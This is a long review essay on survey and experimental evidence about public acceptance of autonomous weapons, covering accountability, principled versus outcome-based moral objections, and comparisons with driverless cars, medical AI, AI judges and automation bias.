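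Rosendorf and colleagues looked for both beliefs in their larger survey. If either were widespread, most people should have seen no difference in accountability between the two drones, but more than half thought accountability would be harder to establish with the autonomous one. This counts against both explanations but does not rule them out. Some people might think a conviction is unlikely after a piloted strike and even less likely after an autonomous one, and so have little reason to choose either drone. Others might think an investigation of an autonomous strike would take longer but would still find the officer at fault. To separate these views, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think punishment is in each case.

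Another possible explanation is that people did not believe the promise. Of the three explanations, researchers have tested only this one experimentally, by choosing at random who read the promise before answering questions about accountability. The promise did not reassure people, but the survey can't show whether they disbelieved it, overlooked it or thought it irrelevant.

They had some reason to think the promise irrelevant. It applied to the strike in general, not just to the autonomous drone, so it did not imply that officers would be equally easy to convict in both cases. It also covered only "unlawful" killing, and accidentally killing a civilian in war is not always unlawful.

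Even a convincing promise might have changed little, because people who saw an accountability problem with the autonomous drone were no less likely to choose it. Another possible explanation, though this comparison is not experimental, is that many people recognise the gap but give it little weight when they choose a weapon. Poll respondents can tick "unaccountable" without giving anything up, whereas respondents in the experiment had to decide which drone should fly, and some of them knew that one was more likely to hit civilians.

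People may also want more from accountability than they were promised in the experiment. Kneer and Christen cite the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish between blame for a past harm, an explanation of how it happened, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens, and the duty of designers and users to prevent future harm. The promise in the experiment covered only blame and the duty to prevent harm. It did not include an explanation of why the program had picked a particular house, so it would not have addressed the concern of an opponent who ticked "unaccountable" because software can't give reasons.

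Accountability may matter more to people as a rule for governments than as a reason to prefer one drone over another. A voter could choose the more accurate weapon for a single mission and still want the law to name an officer who answers for every strike. None of these experiments asked about such a law. Rosendorf and colleagues also tested the promise of accountable officers only with American respondents. According to Peace Research Center Prague, their later four-country experiment varied other factors.

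## Studies that separate moral principle from worry about results

Experiments that vary a weapon's performance can show whether opponents come to accept it, but not whether they have dropped their moral objection or still hold it and think the lives saved matter more. Several recent studies have therefore tried to measure moral principle directly. They find that most people endorse a moral rule against machines that decide who dies, but that those who endorse it most strongly rate an autonomous weapon only a little lower than other people do. Another experiment offers people better and better machines until they accept one. It should identify people who would never accept one, but only its design is public.

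### Moral views that depend on results

Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that evidence can change some moral objections to autonomous weapons. In their account, the stability of a person's opinion depends on two things. The first is whether the person holds it with moral conviction, as a matter of right and wrong rather than of taste or prudence. The second is whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics, such as the lack of a human decision, or the outcomes of using it, such as dead civilians or lost battles.

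Together the answers give four kinds of reasoning. The examples in this table are illustrative, and the last column shows what the theory implies for each kind of opponent.

| Moral conviction? | Concern | Example of an objection | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The weapon itself | No machine should decide who dies | Nothing about its performance |
| Yes | Its results | It is wrong to use a weapon that will kill bystanders | Evidence that it kills fewer civilians than soldiers do |
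| No | The weapon itself | Robots on a battlefield are unsettling | Perhaps familiarity |
| No | Its results | It will break down and waste money | Evidence that it works, or that it saves troops or money |

The second row matters most for interpreting the polls. Someone who thinks it is morally wrong to endanger bystanders would probably choose the Ipsos answer about crossing a moral line, as 66% of opponents did, but might accept a weapon that endangered fewer bystanders. Such people could explain why a moral reason is the most common one in polls, while a small advantage in accuracy persuades nearly half of the respondents in an experiment.

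Horowitz and Maxey tested the framework with two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of Americans run jointly by many universities. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents reasoned in different ways, and that some opinions depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Widespread moral conviction therefore doesn't establish that principled objections are common, because part of that conviction is about results.

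An early draft of the theory, Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally Opposed?* (2020), had a different structure, with four types based on effectiveness and morality: "operational outcome", "moral outcome", "moral instinct" and "technology skeptics". Three of the names fit the table easily. The "moral instinct" group objects to the weapon itself, the "moral outcome" group objects to the harm it does, and the "operational outcome" group cares whether it works. "Technology skeptics" are harder to place, because a person can distrust a technology either for what it is or for how badly it is likely to perform.

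Replacing effectiveness with outcomes made the theory more useful for this subject. A weapon can be militarily effective, destroying its target every time, and still kill everyone in the house next door. Evidence that it hits its target would not persuade an opponent who cares about the neighbours, but evidence that it kills fewer of them might.

The 2020 draft used two rounds of the election survey. If the published article uses the same rounds, Americans gave these answers before ChatGPT was released and before the full-scale war in Ukraine put armed drones in the news every day. The share of Americans in each group may have changed since then, even if the four kinds of reasoning have not.

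### A rule most people accept and a weapon many tolerate

The largest attempt to measure principled objection is *Beyond Killer Robots*, by Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch. For the study, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much the machine does on its own.

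| | AI supports a decision | A human stays in the loop | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield |

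To measure principled objection, the researchers averaged each person's agreement, again from 1 to 7, with three statements:

- Machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.
- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- Using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable.

Agreement was high everywhere, with the lowest average, 5.08, in China. The next table compares agreement with the average ratings of the satellite analysis and of the system that destroys enemy units on its own.

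| Country | Principled objection | Satellite analysis | Autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5.82 | 5.19 | 4.65 |
| Germany | 5.79 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
| Spain | 5.77 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| United Kingdom | 5.70 | 5.08 | 3.89 |
| France | 5.57 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 5.57 | 5.04 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.44 | 5.22 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.37 | 5.40 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.08 | 5.50 | 4.98 |

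The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, which would put every use in every country above it, but later correctly describes the British average as below the midpoint.

Most of these averages are hard to reconcile with the rule respondents had endorsed. Spaniards gave the statement about life-and-death decisions 6.09 out of 7, but gave a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention 4.87. Italians gave the principle the highest score but rated that machine more favourably than people in five other countries did. People in different countries may use the same scale differently, so comparisons between them are rough, but the gap between the rule and the rating also appears within each country.

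The description of the machine explains some of the gap. It is an AI-controlled "defence system", which could bring to mind the systems that already shoot down missiles, and the "enemy units" could be vehicles or drones instead of soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that campaigners worry more about weapons that attack, and expect that describing an offensive weapon would have produced a stronger link with principled objection.

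The question also describes a system that destroys enemy units, with no mention of civilians, hackers or malfunctions. That makes it a fairly good test of principled objection, because people who object on principle should reject the system even when nothing goes wrong. Some respondents, though, may have assumed that something would go wrong.

People may also have agreed with the rule without thinking of it as absolute. A respondent can easily agree that machines should "never" decide on life and death, just as most people would agree that one should never lie. Jungherr and colleagues didn't ask what respondents would do if the machine saved lives, so their measure can't separate those who would refuse any exception from those who were endorsing a sound general principle. They also didn't try to measure objections that depend on outcomes, so their survey can't show which kind of objection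 is more common.

### How far the principle predicts opinion

The researchers then tested which attitudes were associated with support for military AI. Besides principled objection, they measured belief in AI's benefits, belief in its risks, willingness to use military force, confidence in the international order and trust in major powers. Their statistical model estimates how much people's ratings differ with each attitude when the other attitudes, age, gender and education are the same.

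To compare the attitudes fairly, the researchers measured each one in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average, and for belief in AI's benefits it was about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale. The resulting standardized coefficient for that belief was 0.63. If two people are otherwise alike but one is a standard deviation higher on belief in benefits, the model predicts that she will rate military AI 0.63 points higher out of 7.

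| Attitude | All six uses | Three non-lethal uses | Three lethal uses | Autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings benefits | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Military force is acceptable | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AI brings risks | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Principled objection | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

Principled objection hardly predicted support for the six uses taken together (its coefficient was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero). This is unsurprising, since four of the six uses leave the decisions to people and a fifth only jams communications. For the autonomous lethal system, the coefficient was −0.17, a clear effect but less than a quarter the size of the one for belief in benefits. The researchers had not registered this last comparison in advance.

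The effect is modest even across the whole scale. The model predicts that someone who fully agrees with all three moral statements will rate the autonomous system about 0.8 points lower than someone who fully rejects them all. People who applied the rule strictly would give the system the lowest rating, so most of those who endorse it must apply it less strictly.

Many people can object on principle even when the coefficient is small, because it measures only how ratings differ between people with higher and lower principled scores. The average principled score was high in every country. A statement that was harder to agree with, such as one rejecting an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians, might have separated firm objectors from the rest and predicted the ratings better.

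The four questions about AI's benefits asked whether AI would expand the economy, help governments plan and manage crises, help parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with threats to its existence. None mentioned weapons. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people judge military AI largely as they judge AI in general, and suggest that experience with "smart toasters" may matter more than fear of killer robots.

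The survey measured opinions of AI, not experience with it, and it can't establish that one opinion causes the other. Belief in AI's benefits may also be a proxy for confidence in the weapon itself. A person who expects AI to manage crises well probably expects it to identify targets well, and the experiments on accuracy found that this expectation matters a great deal. To separate general enthusiasm from confidence in the weapon, the researchers would have had to ask people how often they expected the system to make mistakes.

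Horowitz and Dean both suspected that some opponents of autonomous weapons simply dislike all weapons. This survey helps test that because it also measured willingness to use force. People who were more accepting of force approved more of military AI, but the link was weaker for the autonomous lethal system (0.13) than for all six uses (0.23). Principled objection still predicted lower ratings of that system among people with the same attitude to force, so it is more than pacifism.

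The share of respondents who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with a stronger principled objection were more likely to answer this way. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, and the results barely changed when they left these people out instead. Neither method shows how these people would have rated the uses, so the survey may slightly understate principled opposition.

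### Why people who see risks in AI are more supportive

People who thought AI risky were slightly more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted, and the link was strongest for the autonomous lethal system. The four risks in the survey were mass unemployment, the manipulation of voters, people losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions, and a threat to human existence from unchecked development. The last two are close to the fear of a rogue machine, and in this survey that fear apparently did not produce opposition to autonomous weapons. This is some of the best available evidence on the question.

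The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous want their own army to have it because an enemy will, as in an arms race. This fits the experiment in which Americans became more supportive of building autonomous weapons after reading that other countries were doing so. The second is that a high risk score may just reflect a belief that AI is important. Someone who follows AI closely may expect both great benefits and great dangers, while someone who thinks AI is mostly hype expects neither.

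A third possibility is that some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Higher numbers meant agreement on the risk questions and approval on the military ones, so a person who habitually chooses high numbers would seem both worried and supportive. Answers to the questions about force show signs of this habit. On average, respondents in Taiwan agreed that their country should do everything it could, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31), and also that the use of force is never justified (5.48). Spaniards also supported the two statements almost equally. Ipsos removed people who rushed or gave identical answers to a whole set of questions, but that would not catch a milder tendency to agree.

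The same habit would hide part of the effect of principled objection, because people who agree with everything would endorse the moral rule and then approve of the weapon that breaks it. The real coefficient for the autonomous system could therefore be more negative than −0.17. The habit might also explain why people with a stronger principled objection were slightly more favourable to the non-lethal uses. Researchers could check for it by wording half of the moral statements so that an objector would have to disagree with them.

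Even without that problem, the finding on risk would not show how much people worry about rogue machines. The score combines the risk of unemployment with the risk of extinction, and someone may fear a superintelligent system in a laboratory without connecting it to a gun that fires at tanks. Analyzing the two questions about control and existence separately from the other two would be more informative.

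### What a fixed aversion looks like

Some weapons seem to repel people regardless of a particular strike's results. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) measured this with a January 2023 conjoint experiment, in which respondents compared options whose features the researchers had combined at random. Because the combinations were random, the average difference between weapons can't come from one having been described as deadlier or more reliable.

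The 1,046 American respondents read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might strike a munitions factory. Each strike had a target country, a type of weapon and a 65% or 95% chance of success, and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents saw ten pairs of strikes, rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5, and chose one from every pair.

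| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06, which could be chance |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
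| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one reduced approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" did. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and the alternative was less likely to, respondents chose the alternative 76% of the time. Results also mattered less when people disliked the weapon. The higher chance of success raised approval by 0.27 points for a conventional strike but only about 0.15 for a nuclear one, and the highest death toll lowered approval by 0.72 points for a conventional strike and 0.30 for a nuclear one.

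A fixed aversion has two signs. People rate a weapon lower than the alternative even when the results are the same, and better results do less to increase their support. Opinion on autonomous weapons shows the first sign, since most of Rosendorf and colleagues' respondents preferred a human pilot when the risk to civilians was equal. But unlike with nuclear weapons, most of those who read that the autonomous drone was modestly safer for civilians chose it.

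The comparison is only suggestive, because the six types did not include autonomous weapons, which Allison and colleagues name as a subject for future research. The weapons also had different advantages in the two experiments. Nuclear weapons were more likely to destroy a factory, while the autonomous drone spared civilians, and Americans in the conjoint experiment cared more about deaths than about success. A fair comparison would include an autonomous weapon as a seventh type, with the same range of death tolls as the others.

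Lower support for a weapon when results are held equal doesn't prove that people object on principle, because respondents may assume consequences that the text left out, such as fallout that lasts for decades. Allison and colleagues asked respondents whether China would strike back. About 87% expected it to after a conventional strike and about 88% after a chemical one, so fear of retaliation can't explain why people disliked chemical weapons so much more. Respondents could also assume that autonomous weapons might be hacked or fail to respond to a recall order, and nobody has yet ruled out these assumptions as an explanation in the same way.

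Aversion to a weapon was also associated with support for banning it. More than two-thirds of respondents strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but fewer than a third strongly supported a ban on cluster munitions. Moderate dislike of a weapon's use in a particular strike may not lead to strong demand for a ban, at least when people have not already learned from a treaty to regard the weapon as forbidden.

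### Raising the offer until people accept

A more direct method is to ask opponents whether anything would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did this for four civilian uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose the uses, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. In three of the four cases (AI-generated art, AI companions and AI in law), the paper reports that most opponents disregarded possible risks and benefits.

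Such answers may exaggerate how firm people are, because it is easier to say that nothing would change one's mind about an unspecified benefit than to refuse a specific number of lives saved. The study also did not cover weapons, where the benefit would often be someone's survival.

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment that asks people to choose between specific options. They planned to survey about 1,500 American adults in the second half of May 2026, but only the design is public. Each participant reads about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. In half of the versions the AI system acts alone, and in the other half a human authorizes each decision or can override it. Participants then choose between the existing system, in which humans decide, and the AI system.

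The first choice mentions no difference in results, so it measures the starting preference. The researchers then say that the AI system performs 1% better, and raise the figure to 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. For anyone who still refuses, they raise it to 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The smallest improvement that a person accepts is their switching point. A person who refuses at every level is a "never-switcher".

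Participants go through this sequence separately for three kinds of improvement. For weapons these are military success, protection of civilians and lower cost, and for judges they are public safety, equal treatment of different groups and lower cost. Participants later say how much worse the AI system may be on one of these in exchange for a gain on another, such as how much military success they would give up to protect more civilians.

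The three sequences could sort people much as Horowitz and Maxey do. Someone who accepts an autonomous weapon once it is cheap enough or wins enough battles has a practical objection. Someone who still refuses it on those terms but accepts it if it protects civilians better has a moral objection that depends on results. Someone who refuses every offer probably objects to the weapon itself, as the theory's first type would.

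Comparing the two forms of control would then test what never-switchers object to. If they are common when the weapon acts alone but rare when a human authorizes each strike, they probably object to the missing human decision. If they are equally common in both cases, they may distrust any AI in war, or object to war itself.

Even refusing every offer would not prove that a participant objects on principle. Some participants may not believe that any machine could be twice as good at protecting civilians, just as some of Rosendorf's respondents may have doubted the figures they read. Because the offers keep improving, others may hold out for a better one. Chan and Kurtis ask participants to explain their reasoning in writing, which should help identify those who did not believe the numbers.

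People can state a view in a survey without having to act on it, so the experiment ends with a decision about real money. The researchers have set aside $100 for a group that campaigns against the AI system in question, either Stop Killer Robots for AI weapons or the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law for AI judges. They will pick one participant at random and carry out that person's decision about the donation.

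Each participant first chooses whether to decide or let a computer pick at random. Those who decide for themselves have five options, and the bonus is largest if they leave the donation alone.

| Decision | Amount donated | Participant's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | $0 | $0 |
| Halve | $50 | $0.50 |
| Keep | $100 | $0.75 |
| Increase by half | $150 | $0.50 |
| Double | $200 | $0 |

People give up 75 cents if they either double the donation to help the campaign or cancel it to hurt the campaign. These choices are the most informative because someone who wanted only the bonus would avoid both. They could still reflect opinions of the organisation as well as of the AI system. For example, someone who wants strict rules for autonomous weapons but no ban might well cancel a gift to Stop Killer Robots.

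Chan and Kurtis intend the first step to identify people who don't care either way. Leaving the choice to the computer has an expected bonus of 35 cents, the average of the five amounts in the table, and they describe choosing to decide as having the same expected bonus. But a participant who chooses to decide and keeps the donation at $100 is due 75 cents if picked. An indifferent person who notices this would choose to decide, and would look the same as someone who thinks $100 is the right amount.

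The researchers also give participants a reason to take the earlier choices seriously by telling them that a letter summarizing the results will go to politicians, including governors and members of Congress, and, for the weapons versions, to NATO's leadership and the UN disarmament committee. This may encourage honest answers, but it may also lead people to send a message by refusing a weapon they would accept in private.

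A final set of questions covers eight moral concerns, including accountability, human dignity, vulnerability to cyberattack and escalation. Chan and Kurtis plan to average all eight into a "Moral Repugnance Index". That average would again mix principled and conditional objections, since better security would reduce the worry about cyberattack but not the one about dignity. They also plan to analyse the items separately, and could check whether people who refuse every offer worry more about dignity or hacking. None of the eight concerns is that the machine might stop obeying its operators.

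## Studies of driverless cars, medicine and courts

When human and machine were equally accurate, most people in the weapons experiments wanted a human to decide. Many accepted the machine once it made fewer mistakes, but a sizeable minority did not. An experiment on surgery produced nearly the same pattern, so the preference is not limited to war. Unlike the weapons studies, research on driverless cars covers hacking. About three-quarters of drivers say they worry about hacking when asked about it, but fewer than one in ten people call it their biggest concern.

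### Machines that decide about lives

The psychologists Bigman and Gray ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada for *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a computer decision-maker and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
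|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

In the surgery story, a boy hit by a car will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. His parents can't be reached, so either a doctor or a computer decides whether to operate. Participants rated the computer lower than the doctor even when the boy recovered. In another study, ratings of both the colonel and the computer rose when the drone strike succeeded, but the gap between them did not change significantly. The aversion therefore can't come only from assuming that machines will get worse results.

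Bigman and Gray think people expect a moral decision-maker to have a mind that can think and feel. Participants gave the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and planning and only 1.20 for feeling, against 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion. But people who dislike a machine for other reasons may also rate its mind lower. And when HealthComp spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions, its score for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but participants found its role hardly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that people find a machine with feelings unnerving.

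People were more willing to involve the computer, HealthComp, when a doctor made the decision. Of the 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide about the surgery after hearing HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and only 4 wanted HealthComp to decide.

Proof of better performance also made people more willing to choose the machine, but only in a direct comparison. When Dr. Jones and HealthComp both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. More than a quarter still preferred the doctor, who would fail five times as often. The experiment with two drones produced a similar jump.

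Bigman and Gray then gave the same success rates to people who judged only one decision-maker. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, yet a computer with a 95% success rate was not significantly more acceptable than one with a 75% rate. The 95% computer scored 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 for an average doctor. This is a reason for caution about the drone experiment, which also put the two options side by side. Voters who hear about autonomous weapons in the news usually judge them alone, so a better error record may do much less to win them over.

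### Later studies that qualify the finding

Many psychologists would call all of this algorithm aversion. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for people who reject a machine that outperforms humans after seeing it fail. Few people have seen an autonomous weapon or a robot surgeon fail, so the public's aversion mostly comes before any experience of the machine's mistakes.

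On average, the aversion is much weaker than in Bigman and Gray's studies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants and found an average Cohen's d of −0.21. At that size, a randomly chosen person who judged a human would give a higher rating than one who judged an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 87% for Bigman and Gray's driving study, where d was 1.60. Responses were more negative to robots than to plain algorithms, and more negative in transport and public safety than in business. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, especially when people judged how competent AI is.

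Yet people in Switzerland became less willing to let AI make serious decisions over part of this period. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults each, one in early 2022 and the other in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The surveys covered seven decisions, including medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without AI rose from 18% to 26%. Events other than ChatGPT's release could have contributed. The two trends are compatible, since a person can come to think AI is competent and still not want it to decide who leaves prison.

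*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) challenges Bigman and Gray more directly. It distinguishes making a moral decision from enforcing a rule that somebody else has made. For example, a company might use AI to check its suppliers for forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in this enforcing role, because they thought a machine had no hidden motives such as greed.

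That bears on Heller's argument that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people wrote. If the public saw the weapon that way, some of its opponents might be less troubled. But the drone experiment described a program that chose its own target, and a rule about forced labour is easier to apply than one about who counts as a fighter. A machine's lack of self-interest may also reassure people less when its task is to kill.

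Other recent work still finds resistance to AI on moral questions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested how far advice from AI moved people's answers to 18 moral dilemmas. AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while AI that gave only a recommendation had less influence. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found across four studies with 2,604 participants that people expect AI moral advisers to judge actions by their total results, and that people distrust advisers who do. Emphasizing the number of lives a machine saves might therefore reinforce one of the reasons for distrusting it.

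### How safe a driverless car must be

Most people are not satisfied with a driverless car that is only as safe as a human driver. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which people demanded substantially greater safety before they would accept one. One cause may be that most drivers think they drive better than average, as a 2019 study found. Someone who believes this would see no safety gain in a car that matches the average driver.

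Respondents in the drone experiment compared a program with a pilot they didn't know, so they had no reason to defend a flattering view of their own skill. That may be why a modest advantage was enough for most of them. Similarly, in a 2018 study cited in the same review, pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

Most Americans were still wary of driverless cars in 2026. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% of whom would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. In *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the market research company JD Power reports that 60% of the 2,898 vehicle owners it surveyed were concerned about personal safety, 58% about the handling of emergencies and 51% about performance in difficult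 conditions such as bad weather. These are worries about error, and good results could in principle remove them.

Opinion on blame is less settled. In a survey of Americans reported by the trade publication Automotive Fleet, half said the driver should be responsible if a car crashes while its self-driving features are in control, and half said the manufacturer should be. Respondents couldn't choose shared blame, so the results don't show how people would divide responsibility if the software missed a pedestrian and an inattentive driver failed to brake. The experiments by McManus and colleagues suggest people would blame that driver less than a driver in an ordinary car.

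The even split means that people can name a responsible party but disagree about which one. After a crash, insurers can also pay the victims before anyone settles who was at fault. J.D. Power's *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2024) found that 57% of vehicle owners thought the owner of a fully automated car would need liability cover. The family of a civilian killed by an autonomous weapon has no comparable insurer.

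### Hacking

Hacking was missing from the Ipsos list of reasons to oppose autonomous weapons, but several surveys have asked about it for cars.

| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| J.D. Power, 2024: 3,000 American vehicle owners | They want to understand what is being done to stop hackers | 80% |
| RunSafe Security, 2025: 2,000 drivers in the United States, Britain and Germany | They worry that cyber intrusions could cause accidents or endanger their lives | 76% |
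| GWI, 2025 | Cybersecurity is their biggest concern about driverless cars | 9% |

Self Driving Cars 360 also reports that fewer than one in five drivers in the RunSafe survey were very confident that their cars were secure. RunSafe sells security software and asked about connected cars in general, including those with a human driver. J.D. Power asked about wanting to know how a company prevents hacking, which is a weaker concern than fear of hacking.

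The 9% comes from GWI's *Autonomous vehicles*, where safety and reliability ranked first at 36%, followed by overreliance on technology at 12%. Hacking was also not among the top three concerns JD Power reported in 2026. The difference between 76% and 9% suggests that hacking is a common worry that seldom ranks first.

Some of the fear of hacking has little to do with autonomy. *Hack my car?* (Degroat, 2017) describes a University of Michigan survey of more than 500 Americans. Most had some concern that hackers could make self-driving cars crash or use them as weapons, and more than half had the same concerns about ordinary cars. Part of the fear of hacked weapons may likewise apply to any weapon with a data link, including the remote-controlled drones that people usually prefer to autonomous weapons. But an enemy army always has a motive to break into a weapon, while few people have a motive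 to crash a stranger's car, so hacking could matter more to opinion on weapons than these surveys suggest.

In 2024, 86% of vehicle owners told J.D. Power that they wanted to be able to take over from a driverless car. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, by Batur and Pendyala, found that 74% of 8,567 American adults wanted the same in early 2026. Like the preference for weapons with an override, these results don't show whether people fear a rogue machine or an ordinary failure. A skilled hacker might also be able to disable the controls.

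### Doctors and judges

People may reject a machine's medical decision because they expect it to be wrong, or because they expect it to overlook what is particular about them. Longoni and colleagues (2019), whom Dong and colleagues cite, found that Americans worried that medical AI would not take account of their unique circumstances as patients.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a larger test of this idea, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Lu and his colleagues. They found that people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal attention. People were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer, although it does so at least as well as doctors, because they think a diagnosis should be personal. The researchers had coders rate how personal each task was, so they compared different tasks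 instead of making a single task more or less personal. Tasks that seem personal may also differ in other ways, such as how frightening a mistake would be.

When people explain their concerns about AI, they mention both error and neglect of the individual. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. Four participants worried about AI errors, two about bias against marginalized groups and four about losing the human element. One said they would be most frightened by a system that no longer recognised that a "person's life has value". This is close to the dignity objection to autonomous weapons, although the kidney system is meant to save lives. Most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, even though many saw flaws in human judgement and hoped that AI could reduce them.

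Bigman and Gray's surgery studies are the strongest experimental evidence that fear of error is only part of the explanation, because participants rated the computer lower than the doctor even after a successful operation. Fear of error still matters a great deal, since 72% of participants chose the computer when they could see that it failed less often than the doctor.

Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctor and judge. Respondents rated how much of each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, a good judge, for example, should have, and how far AI could have each trait. They then rated their fear of AI in the job. Fear was greater where they thought AI fell further short of the requirements. According to heise online's *Significant differences in the fear of AI in professions*, people in almost every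 country feared AI judges most, because of concerns about fairness, transparency and moral judgement. They feared AI journalists least. Average fear was lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

The survey shows that fear and perceived shortcomings are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Bigman and Gray's parole experiment is better evidence that people prefer human decisions, though its scenario favoured the human committee. Participants read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims, which a computer might seem unable to understand. The preference might have been much weaker if the scenario had involved calculating a fine from a fixed table.

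Neither study varied whether anyone could appeal. A defendant might reject a machine's ruling because he can't question the machine or ask a person to reconsider, even if he thinks the ruling is accurate. To measure this, researchers could describe the same AI judge, with the same track record, to all participants and tell only half of them that a human judge would hear appeals.

### What knowledge and experience change

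If fear of AI came mainly from ignorance, people who knew more about AI should rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. They looked for algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies.

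Respondents had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly or fully obscured picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst suggested an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and respondents could then change their own. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often respondents changed their answers after advice from the AI, and compared this with an index of how much they had heard about AI, knew about it and had used it.

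People with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while people who learn more come to understand the technology's limits. The switching rate alone can't show that the experts were wiser, because some of the advice they ignored was correct. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 respondents got both knowledge questions fully right.

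Some respondents read that the AI had gone through "extensive testing and training", and others that its testing was still under way. The assurance raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, compared with a 48-point jump in the drone experiment. The drone text gave people a number for each option, while the aircraft text gave only a general promise. A government that wants to reassure the public about a weapon may need to publish its error rate. In the aircraft task, people also kept the final decision and nobody died, so the result is about taking a machine's advice and may not apply to letting a machine kill.

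More knowledge has not made Americans more confident in driverless cars either. JD Power found that the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while its confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100.

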